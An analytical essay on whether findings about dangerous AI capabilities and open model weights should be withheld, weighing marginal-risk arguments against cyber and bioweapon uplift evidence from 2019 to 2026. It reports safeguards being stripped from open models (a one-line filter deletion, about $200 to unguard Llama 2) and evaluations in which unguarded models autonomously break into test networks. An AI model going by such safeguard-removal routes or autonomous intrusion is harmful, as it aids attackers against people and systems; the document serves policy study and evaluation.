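# The marginal-risk case against withholding findings about dangerous AI capabilities

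## What can be withheld, and who objects to withholding it

People who find that an AI system can help cause serious harm have to decide whom to tell and how much. The finder may be the company that built the system, a government tester or an academic, and the harm may be a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a fake sexual image of a real person. Such a result is a dangerous-capability finding, a term that also covers harmful discoveries that an AI system itself makes. Some people want to keep these findings secret, or share them only with a trusted few, so that attackers cannot learn from them. The opposing argument comes from researchers who favour open AI models and starts from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make this argument most fully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper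 is about releasing models, not publishing findings, so anyone who uses its reasoning against secrecy about findings is extending it.

A developer can withhold a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a user needs to run the model independently. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model (Kapoor and colleagues write "open foundation model"), but people can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. A developer or researcher can also keep a danger secret. Or they can announce the danger but withhold the evidence for it, such as test results that outsiders could use to check the claim. They can also publish the evidence but withhold the method, meaning the prompts, code or data that a reader could use to reproduce the dangerous result.

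A single project can treat these differently. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, describes one in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). In computer-based studies, his team found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, to evade the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. The team worked on the problem confidentially with outside partners for ten months and told the public only after companies had widely adopted better screening. It then described the danger and the evidence in the journal *Science*, but sorted the data and code into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want restricted material must apply to a nonprofit organisation, state who they are and why they want it, and sign an agreement. Microsoft has also campaigned for open-weight models, which is consistent with restricting this material. Someone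 else might want weights closed and test results public, arguing that outsiders need the results to judge whether closing the model was justified.

### Two traditions of disclosure

In computer security, full disclosure means publishing a software flaw in detail so that everyone can check it and defend against it. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, defines a strict version in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, in which the finder publishes everything at once, including sample attack code, and gives the software's maker at most a day's warning. Bruce Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) gives the classic defence. Schneier argued that secrecy works only if hackers cannot find flaws on their own and companies will pay to fix flaws nobody knows about, and he thought neither was true. In his view, companies treat flaws as a public-relations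 problem because flaws hurt users far more than they hurt the company. By his account, companies ignored private reports, dismissed vague public ones as "theoretical", and began fixing flaws only when researchers published complete details. Common practice has since moved to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC prefers this because users deserve to know about flaws, but early publication exposes them to attack. Schneier also accepted coordinated disclosure, but argued that companies hurry to fix flaws only while full disclosure remains a threat.

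Biologists have a different worry, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, named an information hazard. This is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an obvious candidate. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that information is increasingly the field's main security concern, more than physical material, and that existing safeguards handle it poorly. Their cases are work on mousepox, the H5N1 influenza virus and a botulinum toxin. They ask scientists to anticipate the hazard before doing the work and to consider how much the result would help good and bad actors. They then want scientists to disclose the result in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors, rather than keep everything secret.

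Much of the difference depends on how quickly a defender can use what an attacker also learns. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that programmers can often patch software within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw unaided, so publication helps them less than it seems to. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (there was no HIV vaccine when they wrote), and publishing findings about them does little to help the defender. Even when a vaccine is possible, developing and distributing it can take years.

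The case for withholding a flaw depends on whether a fix exists and how fast it spreads, more than on whether the flaw is in computing or biology. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* notes that fixing an internet-connected household device may mean physically replacing it. The flaw that Horvitz's team found was biological, but the remedy was a software patch. Millett's *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) applies the rules of computer security to this kind of screening tool: a flaw should not be published without a patch, and the deadline for fixing it should not be impossible to meet.

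AI fits neither tradition well. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can fix. When CERT/CC warned about a weakness shared by all classifiers trained with gradient descent, a standard training technique, it had no single vendor to notify. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not consider the wider benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

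Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected an argument close to the marginal-risk case. Researchers sometimes excuse a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" I think this objection has force, because if every group reasons from what it expects the others to do, that reasoning leads to the publications it relies on. The objection does not apply to the separate point, which both authors accept, that publication matters less when attackers can discover the finding themselves.

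### From GPT-2 to the 2024 paper

The question of withholding arose for language models in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in fluent prose, and declined to release it in full. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried OpenAI's researchers, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI disclosed these dangers and published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full weights, training data and training code. The researchers knew that others could rebuild the model, but they hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

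In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release. It published successively larger versions and studied the effects of each, while selected partners examined the largest ones in private, and it released the full model in November. At each step OpenAI already argued from marginal risk, five years before Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around the idea. It justified the May version partly by noting that many others could already train something similar. For the final version, it cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, an increase OpenAI judged low.

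It is unclear what the episode proved. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that partial withholding was futile. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the alarm was false or, equally, that the model was too weak for many criminals to want it. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

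The next releases did cause visible harm. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users easily bypassed its filters to make pornographic images, some resembling real people. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a language model Meta had meant for researchers, leaked within days of its release. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that open-weight models could help people obtain pandemic pathogens, and urged policymakers to keep weights from spreading.

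That same month President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It left the dispute over open models unsettled and asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, to report on their benefits and risks. The agency opened a consultation in December and published more than 50 questions the following February. Kapoor and colleagues released their paper a week later. In their summary, they present the paper as help with the disagreement the agency had to sort through, and they call the MIT study a cautionary tale because it had not compared the models with web search.

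### The advocates and their critics

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists at Princeton who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, formerly *AI Snake Oil*. Rishi Bommasani, who led the paper with Kapoor, was at Stanford. Their 22 co-authors included people from EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, from Hugging Face, which hosts them, and from Mozilla AI, Meta and the Open Source Initiative. Several of these organisations had a stake in the outcome, although the authors state that their views are not necessarily their employers'.

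*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* uses a six-step framework to assess how much open-weight models add to the misuse that closed models or older technology such as web search already permit. It finds the existing research insufficient to answer this for most of the misuses it examines, a narrower claim than a general defence of openness. For fake intimate images, it finds that open models already add considerable risk. It also acknowledges that its method cannot weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. Its advice to governments appeared earlier, in the December 2023 newsletter post *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, which recommends investing in early warning of new risks and, without evidence, being cautious about rules that curb the benefits of open models and do nothing to reduce their harms.

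None of this settles whether to withhold a finding about a dangerous capability. The authors value open weights partly because outside researchers, auditors and journalists can then investigate a model, and they ask for more and better evidence of risk. An advocate who demands the publication of findings must also assume that a finding, like a model, is dangerous only to the extent that it tells attackers something they could not otherwise get. On this assumption, publishing the bare fact that a danger exists often seems to add little risk, since a fact is much less useful to an attacker than a working model. The same assumption may favor withholding a new method, because if nothing comparable is available elsewhere, all the risk of publishing it is marginal risk.

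Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, hold that some models will be too risky to open, "at least initially". Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They argue that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, which in the case of Stable Diffusion's safety filter took deleting one line of code. That person can also train the model further on dangerous material without being monitored, and the developer cannot recall the model. Seger and colleagues also answer the objection that openness helps defenders more. Drawing on Shevlane and Dafoe, they reply that flaws in AI models are slow to research and hard to repair fully, and that users who want a forbidden capability have good reason to refuse the safer update.

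They concede that open release had brought large net benefits up to then, that the models of the time arguably fell short of the most extreme risks, and that a model too risky to open today may become safe to open as society gets better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. To keep outsiders involved, they propose staged release, access for vetted auditors and rewards for people who report safety problems. They argued in public that the danger exists, but left out the details of specific technical flaws because they thought publishing them would be irresponsible.

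The two groups agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest, but they disagree about what to do while evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues think it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough to cause extreme harm, and to prepare accordingly. Kapoor and colleagues want proof of added risk before governments burden open developers. Waiting for proof does little harm if dangerous capabilities arrive slowly and leave evidence, but a great deal if a release cannot be undone and the first clear evidence is a catastrophe.

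The same disagreement came back in July 2026, with most of the industry on one side. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American systems, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using such models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Nvidia's copy carries 25 signatures. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter and reports that it had 235 signatures by 2 August. The longer list that Microsoft published includes EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Meta, as well as OpenAI, which had withheld GPT-2.

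The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They add that outsiders cannot see when a closed model fails, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Kapoor and colleagues had likewise warned against assuming that closed release is safer. But the signatories offer no measurements, and they rely on an analogy with the success of open-source software, though Shevlane and Dafoe had warned AI researchers not to take that analogy for granted. Many of the signatories also sell chips, hosting or services for open models.

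Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, replied in a 27 July statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought open weights potentially carry a higher risk of misuse because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In his biology example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

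Amodei proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He wants the question of whether open models pose an increased risk to be settled by the tests "rather than be decided in advance". Kapoor and colleagues asked researchers for similar evidence in 2024, but they would require it before a restriction rather than before a release. Amodei's statement does not say who, apart from the testers, would see the results.

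## How marginal risk is assessed, with cyberattacks as the example

Whoever has to supply the evidence, a model's score on a hacking test is little use until there is something to compare it with. Kapoor and colleagues give no formula for marginal risk, but the idea comes down to a subtraction:

$$M = R_{\text{release}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

Here $R$ is the risk of a particular harm, for instance the chance that someone successfully attacks a hospital's network in a given year, and $M$ is the marginal risk. The baseline can be the world as it stands or a hypothetical world in which the developer offered the same model only through its own service, and the choice can change $M$ greatly. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds a lot of risk to a world without language models, but little to one where scammers already get such emails from a closed model with weak safeguards. The paper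 does not apply the subtraction to findings, which would require replacing the release with a publication and taking as the baseline what attackers already know or would soon discover.

### The six steps

The framework adapts threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what stands in their way. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

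1. Identify the threat. The analyst says what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be, since a lone hacker and a state have different methods and resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing images of child sexual abuse.
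4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that was already there, and a filter that catches scam emails may work whether a person or a model wrote them. But AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police, even though the law already covers them.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

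The authors then checked seven earlier studies against these steps. Each dealt with a different misuse: targeted scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They found the analysis incomplete in six. The seven studies included Seger and colleagues' paper and the MIT study on pandemic pathogens.

The authors caution that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed. It means only that the study does not show, on its own, that open-weight models add to the risk. The survey gives no reason to think these risks are small, although someone looking for an argument against restrictions could easily read it that way.

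### Finding software flaws, as it looked in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues work through two examples, one of which is the automated discovery of software flaws. The threat is that hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit. The authors treat this separately from other uses, such as writing malware, because they think researchers often lump different cyber threats together.

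The risk was already substantial. Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that is usable, and sophisticated attackers were already automating the search for flaws. But defenders build protection in layers, so a flaw in one does not open the rest. They can also run the same search tools on their own systems, and some companies pay outsiders who report flaws.

For the fourth step, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open-weight models. Criminals were advertising tools for this on the dark web, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. Closed models also had less of a safety advantage than one might expect. Their developers can monitor what customers do, but may struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws in a program from a security team checking its own product,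 because both may type much the same request.

The argument that defence is easy draws on experience with fuzzers. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input and records what makes it crash, because crashes often indicate flaws. Fuzzers have long been public, and attackers use them. But a software maker can run one on its source code before releasing the product, and once users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. Kapoor and colleagues expected language models to strengthen defence as earlier automation had. They cited work in which a language model let a popular fuzzing tool test more code, and argued that analysis at machine speed favours defenders because they have better access to their own systems.

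They judged the marginal risk low on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best flaw-finding tools, that defenders would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

The paper does not discuss a weakness in the analogy with fuzzers. After a fuzzer finds a crash, a skilled person still has to work out whether it is exploitable, write the attack and get it into the target's network. When such people are scarce, giving everyone a fuzzer does limited damage. A model that can also do the later steps removes much of that limit.

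The paper reached the opposite conclusion about its other example, fake intimate images. It found considerable marginal risk even though the existing risk was already high. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could train an open-weight model further on pictures of a particular person, and once somebody shared the resulting model, people with no skill could use it. Victims had already come forward. Defence was also much harder than for software, because there is nothing to patch. Many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so stopping their spread was no longer feasible. The paper supported crackdowns on models tailored to this purpose and on distribution of the images. Since applying the framework led to this finding, it is hard to dismiss the framework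 as a device for clearing open models.

### The same example in late 2026

Models have become far better at finding flaws since then. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

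The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether models could carry out whole attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier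 simulations.

The attack was easier than a real one because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. The models are closed, so the test does not measure the marginal risk of any open-weight release. It does indicate what users could do with an open-weight model of the same ability after removing its safeguards.

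It is uncertain how soon such a model will exist. In 2025, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. It later measured narrower gaps, but warned that these do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, the open-weight model behind July's dispute, performed well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. According to the American report, published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than other models' scores.

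On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, which is the kind of evidence of actual misuse that the authors could not find in 2024. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who run software designed for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to models. The agency said the combination makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

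This is good evidence that open-weight models contribute to attacks, but it does not show how much they add. The agency named resold access alongside them, so some attackers might have switched to stolen access to a closed model if no open one had been available. It also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. These attackers were mostly finding forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. That is a different threat from discovering unknown software flaws, so under the paper's rule it needs a separate analysis.

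The three assumptions have not held up equally well. Defenders still have access to very good tools. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month in which nine government organisations used AI models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The models followed flaws from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do. The search cost £13,000 in model usage, and the organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. This is what the fuzzer argument predicts. It is harder to say whether defenders have *better* access than attackers, since many of the same models are sold to both.

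The second assumption, investment, holds in some cases but not others. A large software project may fix flaws faster than ever while its users keep running old versions, and the autumn attackers described by the NCSC relied on organisations that had neglected basic security.

The assumption about the balance between attack and defence now looks the weakest. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacking program gets a clear signal of success when a break-in works, while defence often has no such signal. A defensive mistake also damages the live system it was meant to protect. A bad patch, for example, can cut off a company's remote access. A person therefore has to approve each action, which slows the defender down. On his argument,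 defenders' better access to a system, the advantage that Kapoor and colleagues counted on, may not lead to faster protection.

The NCSC's reassurance about good practice may not last either, because it describes attackers using the models available to them in the autumn of 2026. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices, and the NCSC had reviewed its design, yet two stronger models got through its defences. If open-weight models match those two before networks improve, the 2024 verdict of low marginal risk will be hard to defend. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that the marginal risk of open-weight models in cyberattacks is no longer negligible, though nobody has measured it well.

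### Which baseline?

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, made an explicit marginal-risk argument when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what the most capable models can do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the effect of the removal. A model received a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw and up to three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained on the unfiltered data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81.0%.

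Whether 81.0% is reassuring depends on which model it is compared with. It is 9.5 points below the version that Moonshot held back. It is also 4.7 points below DeepSeek's rival open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, according to Moonshot's own figures, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). But it is 47.7 points above Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open-weight model. Nobody knows how these test scores translate into successful attacks.

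Moonshot used another baseline, saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this, because the comparison uses Moonshot's internal test. A more basic problem is that the best closed models keep improving, so a developer that promises only to stay behind them can release something more dangerous every few months without breaking the promise. A similar score also does not mean a similar risk, since the closed model's developer can monitor users and cut them off.

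The same argument can be made against restricting closed models, by comparing them with open ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published the view that open-weight models had become useful enough for hacking to make restrictions on a closed model look pointless. Its evidence was an earlier Kimi model that did well on structured security tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that matters most here. If developers of open and closed models use each other's models as the baseline, both can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk rises.

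Suppose a certain attack has a 1.0% chance of success in a given year, and five developers each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points. Each release has a marginal risk of 0.2 points when measured against the world just before it, which a regulator might reasonably ignore. After the fifth release, the chance has doubled to 2.0%. A rule that restricts only releases adding more than 0.5 points would not apply to any of the five, although together they add 1.0 point.

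Supporters of the framework can reasonably reply that stopping only the fifth release would prevent 0.2 points of risk, so it would be a mistake to blame its developer for the whole doubling. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, stopping the new one may prevent nothing. Kapoor and colleagues also expressly allow baselines other than the latest release, including hypothetical ones. Their fifth step counts improvements in defence as well. If defenders remove 0.2 points of risk between one release and the next, an attack's chance of success returns to 1.0% each time. Moonshot argued along these lines that open access helps people who audit neglected old code, and that capability should spread gradually. But its own test scores rose from 33.3% for Kimi K3 to 81.0% for its successor within a few months, which seems too fast to call gradual.

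The reply works for a single developer, who cannot control what the others do. It works less well for a government, which can write one rule for all five and would then be deciding about a full point of risk. The example puts numbers on Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what decision to roll out across a whole field. The sensible baseline is what would happen if the decision-maker chose differently, and this is not the same for a company as for a legislature. If one extends this reasoning to findings, a single published detail may add almost nothing to what attackers know, while a general policy of publishing such details adds a good deal.

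Even with the right baseline, the subtraction does not settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out benefits, unforeseen dangers and what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take control. They add that identifying a defence does not ensure that anyone will provide it. Reducing fake intimate images, for example, requires model developers to coordinate with social media companies and with the sites that host tailored models.

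The NTIA, the US agency whose consultation the paper was meant to inform, adopted marginal risk in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights, comparing them with closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time but did not rule out restrictions later, and it recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. Such monitoring can catch a slow accumulation of risk only if officials compare each new model with the technology available on a fixed starting date, as well as with the previous release.

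## Whether AI helps people make biological weapons: the critics' case and the trials

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't judge AI's effect from past cases. Instead, they measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe substitute for one, with AI than without it. Some studies test knowledge of subjects such as virology. Others have people plan an attack on paper, and a few have people work in a laboratory with harmless materials. People who do well on a quiz or a written plan may not succeed in the laboratory, and much of the dispute is about how well the first predicts the second.

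### The critics' argument and the missing baseline

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the alarm about bioterrorism focuses on the wrong part of the problem. They say that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting raw materials, growing cells in a laboratory without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the weapon. They accept that AI could help a little with this, as it does with almost all knowledge work. But most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary bioengineering, so a model that could never help an attacker would also have to turn away bioengineers.

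The argument is that attackers can find the same information without AI, and that lack of information is not what stops them. An experiment can test the first claim by including a group that has only the internet. Testing the second takes laboratory work or a study of how people obtain materials.

The MIT study that Kapoor and colleagues called a cautionary tale, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models…* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), did neither. The researchers asked 17 people, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, to pretend to be bioterrorists and put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. One version had its safeguards, and other developers had retrained the second to remove them. The safeguarded version almost always refused, while the other nearly always tried to help. In one to three hours, nobody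 gathered everything needed to obtain a historical pandemic virus, though one participant came very close.

The experiment compared a model that refuses with one that does not, but it had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift over a search engine alone. Suppose that 6 of the 17 participants had found some crucial piece of information. If 6 of 17 people with only a search engine would also have found it, the uplift is zero, but the experiment would have produced the same result if none of them would have. Participants could also search the web while they used the models, which makes it even harder to attribute what they found to a model. The study is better evidence for a narrower claim, that safeguards on an open-weight model can be removed cheaply. Removing them cost about $200, while Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on training.

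One critic checked the biological citations in the paper by Seger and colleagues, which argues that some future models will be too risky to release openly. None led to a published experiment that could have shown the models to be harmless. Several led to an earlier classroom exercise, run by some of the same MIT researchers, that also lacked a comparison group using only the internet. Others led to statements by Anthropic about data that outsiders could not see. The critic noted that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of this work, and suspected that the foundation had either overlooked the flaw or got the results it wanted.

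Narayanan and Kapoor raised a milder version of the same concern. They wrote that, until recently, much of the evidence came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes a strong interest in catastrophic risks. A study's funding is a good reason to examine its design more closely, but it does not show that the result is wrong, and the missing control group would be a flaw regardless of who funded the work.

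One of the MIT authors replied to the critic in public, agreeing that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous and that the paper did not show that the open-weight models of the time significantly increased the risk. But the author stood by the main claim, which was about future models, arguing that a capable model acts more like a cheap tutor than a search engine because it can explain an experiment and suggest what to check when it fails. The author asked whether sceptics would bet on models having almost no effect on drug research and biology over the next three to ten years, and said that those who would not needed to explain why weapons would be different.

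The critic answered that a closed model would tutor an attacker just as well, because most laboratory questions can have an innocent purpose. This is a marginal-risk argument with closed models as the baseline. The argument counts against restricting open weights as long as the safeguards on closed models are easy to get around.

### The trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American policy institute RAND, soon added the missing comparison group. Teams planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not produce significantly better plans, but they were using public models with safeguards on, and the models' refusals hindered them.

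OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of access to information, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, while the others had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

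Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI's trial was much better than earlier work because it had a baseline, but still too narrow. Making a weapon takes far more than a few hours of looking things up. An attacker first needs a laboratory, chemicals and equipment, and the trial did not test whether AI helps anyone obtain them. OpenAI had likewise noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

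According to Walsh (2024), critics also objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Researchers who make many comparisons often apply such corrections because otherwise some results will look significant by chance. But the corrections also raise the risk of dismissing a real effect, which may be the worse mistake when the effect is help with a biological weapon. OpenAI said that with 100 people the trial could detect only very large effects. The result is therefore compatible with either no uplift or a modest uplift for experts.

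By the end of 2024, the critics could cite a review of this work, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), including Kapoor and Bommasani. It found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that existing language models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. Of the four studies of language models in its table, the most alarming was the only one without an internet comparison. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on all of the other three. Peppin and colleagues called for research on the whole chain from intention to attack, including materials, skills and laboratories.

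The review fairly described what researchers had shown by then, but its reassuring conclusion was based on small trials that could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some of its authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which both develop language models, so the critics may have conflicts of interest too.

### Planning and knowledge with the models of 2025

The results changed when researchers tested newer models. In May 2025 Anthropic published a planning trial in the system card, or safety test report, for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. That is an uplift of about 2.5 times, compared with 1.7 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan still contained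 critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 therefore narrowly passed this test. But outside experts reported substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and the model did well on long virology tasks. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons. As a precaution, it released the model with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company measures success against a fixed baseline of what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

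Anthropic made this classification because it could not show the model was safe enough, not because it had found the model dangerous. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it went further and treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, for chemical or biological weapons that are not novel. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons.

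Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the planning trial as an update to RAND's result, since models had improved a great deal in between. That is plausible, but better models may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had also removed the safeguards that hampered RAND's teams. The figure of 2.5 is also imprecise because each group had so few people. RAND also published a more alarmed assessment, by different authors from its 2024 trial report. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. Such examples show what a model will explain, but not how much better its users would do than people with a search engine.

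*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people using the internet alone with people who also had several AI models, mostly from the first half of 2025. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of knowledge and computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

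The paper's summary describes these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or a success rate of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large gain. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that both groups tried, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

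The control group could use the internet, which supposedly contains the answers, and still got about 95% of them wrong. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the internet is an adequate substitute for AI. A public fact can still be out of reach for someone who does not know what to search for or cannot tell which of two sources is right.

One result fits the critics' view better. On a long virology task, novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task and suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, the models were mainly helping people find the right source. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also make this result harder to interpret.

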